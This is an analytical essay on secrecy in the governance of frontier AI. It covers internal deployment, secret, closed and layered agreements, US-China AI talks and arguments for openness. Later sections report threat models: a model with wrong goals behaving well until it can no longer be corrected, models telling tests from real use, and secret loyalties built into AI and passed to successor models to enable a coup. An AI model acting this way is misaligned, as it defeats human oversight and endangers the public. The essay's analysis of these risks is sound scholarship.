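# Secrecy and compartmentalisation in the governance of advanced AI development

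## What can be kept secret, and from whom

The governance of advanced AI is the body of laws, agreements and company rules meant to keep the most capable AI systems from causing serious harm. Some of these rules bind one company, some bind a company and a government, and researchers have proposed others that would bind rival states. The parties may agree to limit what they build, test models before use, or plan for emergencies. They may also agree to keep some or all of this secret, as governments have long done with weapons and bank rescues. People disagree about whether they should do so with AI. Much of the disagreement stems from the fact that the company that builds a model learns what it can do before anyone else does.

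### How developers build a model, and who learns what it can do

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and happens in stages. The developer first gathers and cleans an enormous body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) until the model reproduces the patterns in those data. In post-training, engineers train the model further on selected examples and reward the outputs they want, alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then connect the model to other software, such as a chat window, a filter against harmful requests, or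 tools for running code. The last stage is deployment, when people start to use the system.

In internal deployment, a developer uses a model inside the company, often before the public knows it exists. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be used this way first, because the scarcest labour an AI company could automate is that of its own researchers. Staff who work with a model every day learn far more about it than its test scores. They may also work with a stronger version. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) describe internal models that comply with any request and can read the company's code or launch training runs. Customers who later get the same model with filters and refusals see less of what it can do.

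Once a company sells a model, users report faults, researchers probe it and competitors compare their own models with it. While the model is used only inside the company, outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where inspectors from the US regulator work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies must submit trial protocols before testing begins. AI companies sometimes disclose information about a model before releasing it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model, and reported a leap in its cyber capabilities, before release. Anthropic still decided when to publish and which measurements to report.

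Estimates of the gap between a capability's first existence and its announcement are guesswork. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, puts it at roughly three to nine months. GPT-4 fits that range, since OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities will advance further in the same few months. A wide gap makes it likelier that capabilities will outrun society's ability to understand and respond to them, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*.

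A developer learns about its model before outsiders do, but what it learns can be wrong. Tests before deployment do not reliably predict how a model performs in real use, and some models now distinguish a test from real use. Not everyone in the company shares this early knowledge, either. Kokotajlo expects a firm with an AI as good as the best humans at every cognitive task to confine the knowledge to a few teams, the leadership and the security staff.

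### Five things an arrangement can hide

The parties to an agreement can separately hide its members, terms, thresholds and the evidence gathered under it. They can also hide that the agreement exists, which hides all the rest. Outsiders who do not know an agreement exists cannot ask for its text, challenge it, or notice when someone breaks it.

The members of an agreement can be kept secret even when everybody knows the agreement exists. A company deciding whether to hold back a risky model will want to know whether its competitors have made the same promise. In August 2026, the White House finished a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but would not say what it contained or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

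Terms are what the parties must do, such as hand over a model for testing, report an accident or stop a training run. Parties often publish the terms in outline but withhold the working details. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order behind that framework, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners. The published order also provides for nondisclosure requirements but does not spell them out.

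A threshold, or trigger, is the measurement or event at which a duty begins. The same order has the director of the National Security Agency decide, through a classified benchmarking process, which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for sorting systems by risk are public. A secret threshold doesn't show attackers what officials consider dangerous, and developers can't aim to score just below it. But developers also can't work out for themselves whether the duty applies, so the order lets them ask. Even when a trigger is public, it can leave many models out of view. Kwon and Casper point to a 2025 US federal bill under which enforcement begins only when a company releases a system externally,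 so a model kept inside the company would not trigger it.

The evidence, meaning test results, accident reports and inspection records, can be kept secret even when the parties are open about everything else. The US standards agency NIST, for example, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The companies' names and the purpose of the agreements were public, but the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that CAISI, the federal government's main AI testing unit, does share information with the public about what models can do. CAISI does this by habit rather than duty, which makes the sharing easier to end.

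There are good reasons to withhold evidence. Researchers who study verification, which means checking that a party keeps an agreement without relying on its word, worry that an inspection open enough to prove compliance may also expose sensitive information to a rival. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses "confidentiality" to mean protecting models, data and code from unauthorised access, above all from theft. The conflict between proving compliance and protecting this information is called the transparency-security trade-off, and it affects the evidence far more than the rules.

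Secrecy can also be temporary. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer could immediately tell auditors and regulators which family an internal model belongs to, and tell the public after a short delay.

### The audiences

People who argue about "secret AI agreements" are often thinking of secrecy from different groups. The groups that matter here are rival states, allies, legislatures, courts, other firms, the developers' own staff, and the public.

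Secrecy is usually aimed at rival states, which are also the best equipped to uncover what is hidden. Kokotajlo recalls that the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and adds that its leaders hid it from Congress partly for fear of losing their funding. Legislatures may therefore be excluded because they could stop a project, rather than because they would leak it. Keeping secrets from allies creates a different problem, because their citizens may use the same models and their officials may have to plan around rules they have never read. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that US allies are among those left guessing about the American framework.

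Courts depend on others to bring them disputes, so if the injured party does not know of an agreement, no judge will hear about it. But a judge can examine sealed papers, and so can learn secrets that are kept from the public.

Other firms can benefit when a developer discloses information, but they can also be harmed when a government withholds it. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company that publishes a large shift of computing power towards internal use may push competitors to speed up their own automated research. Smaller firms worry instead about what governments withhold. Stan (2026) writes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers, who publish their models for anybody to download, were largely absent from the preview of the US review framework.

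A developer's staff are the people most likely to see a breach of an agreement. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes among six largely independent ways of verifying compliance. Such a programme cannot work if the engineer who sees a forbidden training run does not know it is forbidden. Legal protection for whistleblowers varies. According to Kwon and Casper, California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain employees who report problems, but New York's does not.

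A government can brief a committee, an ally or a judge in confidence. The public, which bears much of the risk, is the only audience that nobody can inform this way, because rivals and competitors learn whatever the public learns.

### Secret, closed and layered arrangements

Three terms describe the main combinations of what is kept secret and from whom. In a secret arrangement, the parties hide the agreement's existence from outsiders. In a closed arrangement, outsiders know the agreement exists, but the parties withhold its terms from the public. In a layered arrangement, the rules are public, but the parties show the evidence gathered under the agreement only to named bodies, such as a regulator or an auditor.

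| Type | Example | What the public can know | What is hidden, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | The Quebec Agreement of 1943 between the US and Britain on atomic weapons | Nothing, while the secret holds | Its existence and all its contents, from Congress and the public |
| Closed | The US voluntary framework of 2026 for reviewing frontier models | That it exists, and its outline in the executive order | Its detailed terms, from the public, allies and firms outside the process; its threshold, within a classified process |
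| Layered | California's SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier AI | The law and the duties in it | Developers' quarterly summaries of the risks of internal use, which go to the state in confidence and not to the public or competitors |

The borders between these categories are not sharp. "Closed" fits the American framework better than "layered", even though the executive order is public, because a company or citizen who reads the order still cannot tell how the review works in practice. The White House had not yet published the framework on 10 September 2026, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). SB 53 is a statute, not a bargain, but it divides knowledge as a layered agreement would. It also shows how thin the evidence can be, because the state receives summaries rather than the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in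 the law for independent verification.

An auditor that a company chooses and pays is a weaker check than a regulator with a right to see the files. Six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House in September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists internal controls and an internal team to check them among the accord's public commitments. The companies later agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

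### How organisations keep secrets, and what secrecy can do to conduct

A government classifies information by formally marking it according to the damage its release would do, and penalises anyone who discloses it. The United States uses three levels: confidential, secret and top secret. A school exam board does something similar when it seals a paper, stamps it with the time at which teachers may open it, and dismisses anyone who shows it to a pupil earlier.

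Under the need-to-know rule, someone with general permission to handle secrets may see a particular secret only if their task requires it. For example, an exam board may trust its chemistry examiner completely and still have no reason to show her the French exam.

Compartmentalisation divides knowledge within an organisation so that each person learns only what their task requires. An exam board could ask ten teachers to write one question each, so that no single teacher could leak the whole paper, but then the teacher who wrote question four could not notice that question seven gives away the answer. Companies can divide knowledge without any government marking. Stix and colleagues recommend something close to this for powerful internal models, with tiers of staff access based on necessity and, potentially, on security clearance.

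Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss, or because nobody can see what one does. The two causes call for different remedies. Suppose a family builds on a flood plain in a country where the state helps pay for flood damage. Raising the house on stilts would cost $10,000 and save an average of $20,000 in damage, so a family that bore the whole loss would do it. If the state pays 60 per cent of the damage, the family saves only $8,000, and the stilts are no longer worth buying. Monitoring the family would not change this, because everyone can already see whether the house is raised.

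An electrician who works for a fixed price and whose cables are hidden behind plaster can save $500 by using poor cable. The penalty is $2,000, but inspectors open only one wall in ten, so the expected penalty is $200 and using poor cable is still profitable. More inspection would remove the incentive, but it would not help with the house on the flood plain.

Secrecy may have opposite effects on two temptations for developers to take less care. A developer might take less care if it expects the government to rescue it after an accident, but a rescue plan it doesn't know about can't tempt it. A developer whose strongest model runs only inside the company might take less care because outsiders can't see what it does, so secrecy creates the temptation.

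### Three positions

Supporters of secret or closed arrangements argue that publicity would spur rivals, reveal weak points to adversaries, and let firms take risks because they could rely on emergency plans. Supporters of openness respond that a small group working in secret will make worse decisions and gather too much power. Kokotajlo, who used to fear that openness would intensify the race, now argues that the public should know what the latest systems can do, though he would still keep the weights from terrorists. Others would publish developers' obligations but let only trusted bodies see the details of how they comply, as Charnock and colleagues propose for internal models.

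The three camps disagree about whether hiding progress from rivals makes a race safer or just leaves competitors knowing less about each other, and whether keeping rules and rescue plans secret makes developers more or less careful. They also disagree about what is lost when a legislature, an ally or a company's own engineers are not told, and how long such a large secret could last. The third camp's case depends heavily on whether inspectors can prove compliance without taking the secrets they were sent to protect. Anyone who wants to divide knowledge inside a project has to say who will be able to notice a mistake.

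## The case for secret or closed arrangements, and how one would be built

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a secret or partly hidden international agreement on AI. The detailed published plans are for open agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone building AI far more capable than people. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has draft treaty text for a group of democracies to build such AI jointly. The arguments for secrecy come from research on trade, intelligence and nuclear weapons. The step-by-step design below combines that research with parts of the open plans.

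### Bargaining out of public view

*Open-Door or Closed-Door?* (2004), by the political scientist David Stasavage, models how an audience at home affects a negotiator. Voters cannot observe whether their representative shares their interests, so they judge her by the positions she takes. If the talks are public, she can prove her loyalty by demanding more than the other side will accept. Publicity helps voters hold her to account, but it also makes the talks more likely to fail.

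Suppose an official is negotiating a limit on training runs. The other side will certainly accept a moderate limit, which is worth 6 points to her country. A strict limit would be worth 10, but the other side has only a 30 per cent chance of accepting it, so proposing it is worth 3 on average. If the talks are private, she proposes the moderate limit. If they are public, a moderate proposal makes her look weak, and she counts the damage to her career as a loss of 4. Proposing the moderate limit is then worth only 2 to her, so she demands the strict one and the talks probably collapse.

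American officials have a similar problem. Donald Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yet after he met Xi Jinping in November 2026, he said that both leaders want regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. An official who discussed limits with China on camera would have to reconcile them with Trump's stated opposition to "globalist regulation".

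Stasavage's model, however, supports closed talks much better than it supports secret terms, because governments can bargain in private and then publish what they agree. Even when the terms are published, private talks give a negotiator some protection from voters who might punish her for concessions, because voters who see only the result cannot tell whether she gave way too easily or the other side refused to move.

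### Evidence that states share only in confidence

A state may learn from a satellite, an intercepted message or an informant that another state is breaking an agreement. If it publishes the evidence, the violator can work out the source and shut it off, but staying silent lets the violation continue. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that an international body can resolve this problem by acting on the evidence without circulating it.

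They tested the argument on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, using data on the intelligence states had given it and on all known cases of nuclear proliferation. After the agency improved its protection of intelligence, states shared more with it, and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. Their book *Secrets in Global Governance* (2020) extends the argument to areas such as trade disputes and war crimes, and to companies' commercial secrets. AI involves both intelligence and commercial secrets, since a state may find a hidden data centre by spying, and a company may have to reveal how it trained a model to prove what it trained.

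However, the nuclear evidence comes from a system with public rules. Anyone can read the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency conceals only what it learns. Carnegie and Carson also concede that confidential sharing gives well-informed states a subtle influence over the agency, because they choose what it sees. A supporter of hidden rules could answer that AI rules sometimes reveal the evidence behind them, as when a ban on a training technique shows that the technique works. That justifies hiding a few technical clauses, but hardly a whole agreement.

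### Agreements that would not survive publication

The legal scholar Ashley Deeks argues in *A (Qualified) Defense of Secret Agreements* (2017) that some worthwhile agreements are feasible only in secret. She does not defend secrecy in general.

The 1962 settlement of the Cuban missile crisis is a well-known bargain of this kind. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba, and the United States publicly promised not to invade. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, also privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey within months, on condition that Moscow kept this secret. If the trade had been public, the United States would have appeared to sacrifice an ally in response to a Soviet threat. A government today might likewise be willing to slow its leading AI company if a rival did the same, but unwilling to admit this to voters who want their country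 to win the AI race.

A deal may be feasible only in secret because the public would reject it, perhaps for good reason. The Cuban bargain was also unusually easy to hide. It required a single act, few people had to know about it, and the Soviet Union could see whether the missiles had gone. A limit on AI training would bind many teams for years, and a rival could not easily confirm that they were complying. Deeks's side can reply that the public sometimes objects to a bargain's appearance rather than its terms, and can judge it more fairly later. This reply is convincing only if the parties have committed to telling the public later.

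### Information that helps an adversary

Disclosure can also do harm directly, by showing a rival what is possible. Suppose a rival company sees four plausible ways to give a model some new ability, each takes six months to try, and only one works. Trying them in turn takes 15 months on average. If the company learns which one worked elsewhere, it needs only six. A published threshold can also help attackers and developers who want to stay just below it.

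Secrecy has a poor record of stopping determined states. Jogalekar, in *What Would an AI Treaty Between Countries Look Like?*, points out that nine states acquired nuclear weapons despite efforts to keep the technology secret. Secrecy that only delays others can still be worthwhile if the delay is long enough for someone to use it.

Concealment can also frighten the rival it is meant to hold back. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that early agreements to avoid secrecy may be critical, because countries may otherwise suspect one another of running hidden AI projects. It suggests, for instance, an international ban on data centres in bunkers or submarines. Supporters of a secret agreement between rivals have a good answer, because the two parties could tell each other what they hide from everyone else. But this weakens their case for secrecy, since each party would be disclosing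 information to the rival most able to exploit it.

### The US-China channel

The United States and China have been building a closed arrangement since 2026. Their leaders agreed in May to hold intergovernmental talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 7 September, a journalist asked China's foreign ministry about reports of coming talks, and it replied only that the two sides were in communication (Shao and Feng, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*, 2026). On 24 September, the commerce ministry announced that a first dialogue had already taken place during a round of trade talks in the United States (Yicai, *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026).

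Both governments then published short statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. The leaders had described their aims differently before and during the summit, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Their accounts diverged further in November, when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's televised account, and Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese one.

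| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next meeting, as announced in September | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Aim, in the leaders' words | Trump wants to leave AI "exactly where it is", and says China does too | Xi wants AI to remain under human control |
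| Shenzhen, November | No major military operation without a human involved | The two countries should prevent security risks and keep AI under human control |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, so the first three differences matter little, but the last one matters more. According to VOA, no written statement after the Shenzhen talks contained the military understanding. The Chinese foreign ministry's account did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither government has said which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. China could therefore say later it agreed only to a general principle.

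Something similar had happened in May, when an American fact sheet announced understandings on Iran and North Korea that Chinese statements did not affirm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. This vagueness lets each leader describe the bargain in terms that suit his own public, much as Stasavage's argument would predict. It also means that nobody outside the talks can say what the two sides promised.

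The incident channel is just as hard to assess. The White House did not say when it would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would have to reveal, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In a November speech, Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. A week later, public statements still did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Outsiders cannot tell whether the governments are withholding these details or have not agreed on them.

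The two sides set the next round of talks for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. There seem to be no reports that the talks took place. Meanwhile, relations over chips worsened. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. On 4 December, Beijing accused unnamed countries of creating a "technological iron curtain" through export controls, according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

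Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If he is right, the two countries could reach an agreement only by leaving it vague. A more ambitious arrangement would have to settle many of the points the incident channel leaves open.

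### Building an arrangement: members, institutions and text

Two governments whose companies build frontier models could each promise that no company under its jurisdiction will begin a training run above an agreed size without the other government's consent. Both could also promise to pause training if a model shows a specified dangerous ability.

The designers of a closed arrangement first have to choose its members. The MIRI draft starts with the United States and China on its governing council, and favours a small membership because fewer parties can respond faster. Forethought proposes nine founders. Five are the "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, chosen because they are essential to the supply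 of chips.

A secret arrangement works better with two members than with nine because fewer people could leak it. Two rivals could also cooperate while still competing in public. But they would lose the means to influence other countries. Forethought proposes giving countries that stop training frontier models a share of the project's equity and cheap access to its AI. The members of a secret arrangement could not offer such rewards without revealing it, so a third country could catch up while the two leaders held back.

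Each government must then decide what to tell its own institutions. In the United States, the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the executive to report international agreements to Congress, with classified ones going to the foreign affairs committees in confidence. A closed arrangement can comply with this, but a fully secret one would have to avoid the law, perhaps by remaining an informal understanding. Keeping Congress out removes a possible veto, but the president then cannot ask it for new powers. The American review of frontier models is voluntary, so a president might secretly promise a pause that he has no legal power to impose on a company.

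Some parts of the arrangement have to be public. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that even the incident channel would first need domestic systems in both countries requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. A government could publish such a reporting rule while keeping the foreign agreement behind it secret. Companies would know what they had to report, but not that a rival government might receive a warning as a result.

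The parties also need a way to prove later what they signed. Each would keep an original, but a government could lose its copy in a change of power or quietly alter it. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program computes from the text, would expose any alteration because changing even a comma produces a different string. If the parties add random characters to the text first, nobody can use the string to test guesses about the contents. They could leave the fingerprint with a neutral state, which would know that a document existed but not what it said.

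They could also lock the text so that no member could open it alone. Forethought suggests something like this for model weights, if it proves technically feasible. The project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. With nine founders, six would have to agree, while with only two, either could block decryption.

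Restricting access to the text of a secret agreement reduces the risk of a leak, but it also excludes the lawyers and translators who would normally compare the two language versions. When the US and Chinese governments used different names for the same dialogue in public statements issued a day apart, journalists noticed at once. A more serious difference between two secret texts could go unnoticed for years.

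### Thresholds, triggers and inspection

The parties could define a forbidden training run by the amount of computing it uses or by what the finished model can do. Officials can estimate computing before a run starts but can test a model's abilities only once it exists. The example agreement uses both measures, with a computing limit on starting a run and a test result that triggers a pause.

If the threshold is secret, attackers and developers cannot plan around it, but companies have to ask the government whether a planned run is allowed, and outside researchers cannot point out that the figure is wrong. Outside criticism matters because computing limits go out of date. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability each year, then in two years a run at today's limit will produce a model as capable as one that needs four times as much computing today. The parties would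 have to revise the figure regularly, relying only on their own experts.

The trigger for action can be defined narrowly or broadly. For the US-China channel, Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce many more warnings, and each would reveal something about a company's systems. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks with AI. She says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

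Under the example agreement, a company that found the dangerous ability would report it to a national body. That body would check the report against the threshold and warn its counterpart, and both governments would then order the pause. A joint technical group would decide when training could resume. Keeping the alert secret gives engineers time to fix a flaw before attackers hear of it, but leaves hospitals and other companies that use the same software without a warning. If several companies suddenly stopped training, outsiders might notice and mistake the pause for a breakthrough or an attack.

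Each party would want to check that the other had really stopped. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that even a mild limit on the size of training runs needs verification. The MIRI draft relies partly on the United States and China each gathering information independently, which suits a secret arrangement because neither has to reveal its sources to a third party. Whistleblowers would be of little help, though.

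### Disputes, exit and disclosure

Suppose one party's satellites show a new data centre drawing far more power than the agreement seems to allow, and the other party says the centre serves ordinary customers. The two could take the matter to a joint commission that meets in private, because privacy makes it easier for a government to admit a mistake and correct it. The United States and the Soviet Union set up such a commission in the 1970s to discuss compliance with their arms control treaties, although the treaties themselves were public.

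If the commission fails, the parties have few other options. Under Article 102 of the UN Charter, a party cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before any organ of the United Nations, which rules out the International Court of Justice. The injured party also cannot rally other countries without exposing the agreement. It can retaliate or threaten to publish the agreement. That threat is most effective against a leader who has hidden the agreement from a legislature that could punish him for it. A secret arrangement between a democracy and an authoritarian state may therefore give the authoritarian state more leverage.

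Exit rules have to prevent a party from gaining a head start by leaving. If a rival needs two months to assemble the chips and data for a large training run, a party that prepared in secret and could start training on the day it withdrew would gain a two-month lead. A notice period of at least two months, during which the limits still apply, removes that advantage. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and a departing state must notify the UN Security Council as well as the other parties. Under a secret arrangement, only the other party would hear of a withdrawal. A government could then leave, or later return, without embarrassment, but its allies, unaware of the limit, would not know when it stopped protecting them.

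The parties could also agree when the secrecy will end. A fixed date is hard to evade, but it may fall in the middle of a crisis. Tying the end to an event, such as a serious accident or a withdrawal, fits the circumstances better, but the parties may disagree about whether the event has happened. The Forethought treaty text combines the two for a similar problem. Its interim arrangement gives way to a permanent one no later than five years after the arrival of AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work, or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. A disclosure clause could likewise require publication after five years or after the first confirmed breach, whichever comes sooner.

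Releasing the agreement in stages would preserve some of the protection. The parties might first reveal that it exists, then its terms, and finally the thresholds and inspection records once those no longer help an attacker. They would need a third party to hold the text and publish it on the due date, because the government with the most to hide would have the most reason to ask for an extension. The disclosure clause would also affect officials before that date, since they would know that voters and successors would read what they had signed.

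## The case for openness

In a 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo considers the months in which a company might first have AGI (artificial general intelligence) and use it to build something stronger. He defines AGI as an AI as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He argues that outsiders must know about the system during those months, while they can still influence what happens. He writes about secrecy inside a project, but his objection applies to any agreement that leaves the same few people in charge. A clause that publishes a secret agreement after five years, for example, would come far too late to meet his objection.

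### Why leaders would hide a breakthrough

Kokotajlo predicted that once AI could automate the company's research, its leaders would try to delay announcements beyond the three to nine months he guessed was typical in 2025. He expects them to worry that publicity could cause a backlash and general chaos, and that competitors might race harder to catch up. Privately, they might also fear that someone would shut the project down. Their secret would be easier to keep than earlier ones. Google employees exposed both Project Maven, the company's work on drone footage for the Pentagon, and Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China. A company whose AI does most of the research needs fewer employees who might expose it.

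He thinks even entirely selfish leaders would tell the president about the project. If an engineer warned the White House that the company was ignoring signs of danger, a president who knew nothing about the project might stop it. But if the leaders had already asked him to help keep a dangerous technology out of Chinese hands, the president would probably see the engineer as a traitor. The White House could also help the company prevent leaks and discredit anyone who spoke out. The president could not evaluate the company's safety claims himself, and each outside expert he consulted might leak the secret.

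The prediction that AI companies will hide their progress rests on assumptions about their motives, and some motives favour disclosure. A company that needs investors, for example, has a reason to hint at its success. One reader of the AI Futures Project essay suspects that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening, but that without a more credible source, outsiders can dismiss their claims as hype.

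### Who would judge whether the system is safe

In Kokotajlo's scenario, a few dozen people would be responsible for aligning the AI, which means giving it the goals and limits its developers intended, and for checking whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of company leaders and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. They might have to decide, for example, whether to retrain the system so that people could monitor its reasoning, at great cost and without knowing whether the method would work. Before the first atomic test, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and concluded that it would not. Kokotajlo expects disputes about AI to have similar stakes but to involve less calculation.

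Kokotajlo is most worried about hidden failures. Developers can see and fix a model's bad answers, but a model with the wrong goals might behave well until they could no longer correct it, so a single failure of this kind could be catastrophic. Rockets still explode despite detailed simulations and well-understood physics, and engineers learn from each explosion. AI developers have no comparable laws for predicting which goals a training process will produce. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe is aligned. He gives percentages for the possible outcomes, but they total 95 and include two categories he never defines, so they add little to the argument.

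Kokotajlo claims that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. If each reviewer had an independent 1 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw, 30 reviewers would have a 26 per cent chance of catching it between them, and 300 would have a 95 per cent chance. Going from 300 to 10,000 would add little. On this simple model, a government could get most of the benefit by consulting a few hundred experts in confidence.

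A panel of experts might not be independent. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 transparency plan* argues that such a panel relies on officials to choose the right people, and that experts from rival AI companies would still be biased against regulating their industry. Adding members does not help if everyone on the panel shares a blind spot.

A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, writes in Planned Obsolescence about the limits of confidential review. METR spent months gathering information from AI companies about the risk that people could lose control of the companies' systems. Its staff had to link each question to a specific danger, so they could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. When they could discuss the answers with a wider range of peers, many new considerations came up. The researcher does not say whether any of these changed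 METR's conclusions, but the account supports Kokotajlo's view that a small circle overlooks things.

### How a few people could seize power

If the developers succeed in aligning the system, a few people will control an AI that could help them take over the government. They could end up doing so without having planned it. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who fear being tried for their earlier reckless decisions and ask their AI how to avoid a trial.

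The danger depends partly on how many projects there are. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers what would happen if Western countries merged all their AGI development into one project. The merged project would have no Western competitors with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, and would probably work more closely with the US government. Its founders could write limits into its rules, but a project with enormous power could abandon those rules more easily than it could escape competition.

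Forethought guesses that merging Western companies' AI projects into one would probably do more harm than good, but is very unsure. A merger would reduce racing between those companies, though China might speed up in response. A single project could spend more on security, but it would also attract more serious attacks. Forethought later drafted a treaty for a joint project of democracies, so it does not reject centralisation outright. Centralisation also does not require secrecy. A single project could publish its capabilities and risk analyses, which Forethought suggests as a safeguard, and competing companies could still all hide their best models.

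*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes several ways AI could help a small group seize power. Publicity would work better against some of these than others. A leader could openly replace officials with AI systems that obey only him. In one of the paper's scenarios, a popular president announces such a plan and carries it out despite media outcry and resignations.

A secret loyalty, by contrast, depends on concealment. A military robot with such a loyalty might pass its security tests and later join a coup. Today a developer would struggle to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model unnoticed, because the work would involve too many people. A chief executive whose AI systems did the research could do it without telling any human. The first model with the loyalty could then build it into its successors, until the army deployed one of them.

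A few people could also keep the most powerful models for themselves, and others might know this and still be unable to match them. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to share capabilities, as well as information about them, with several independent parties. A reader commenting on a forum version of their paper, *AI-enabled coups*, argues that people who seize power with AI would make it easier for a misaligned system to take over, because they must trust the AI with that power and cannot easily use other humans to restrain it.

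Another reader of the AI Futures Project essay doubts that openness would keep power from concentrating. The reader argues that if the developers disclosed their work and tried to let everyone help decide the AI's goals, the government could take control and subvert the process. Kokotajlo claims only that a small group is less likely to seize power if the rest of society knows what is happening. This is convincing when the threat is secret loyalties, but much less so when it is a president who acts in the open.

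### What Kokotajlo would make public

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he feared that someone would win the race by neglecting safety or by using AI to seize power. He now thinks rivals will race about as hard as they can whether or not companies announce their progress, and that even well-meaning winners would be tempted to abuse their power. He had also given too little thought to the many options between total secrecy and publishing a model's weights.

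He would start by asking chief executives to promise publicly that they will not train AGI in secret. Companies would then commit to specific disclosures, or governments would require them:

- Once a model reached a set score on certain benchmarks, its developer would publish its best internal results on all the capabilities of interest.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get closely monitored access to every model the company was still using internally, to study its alignment and try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
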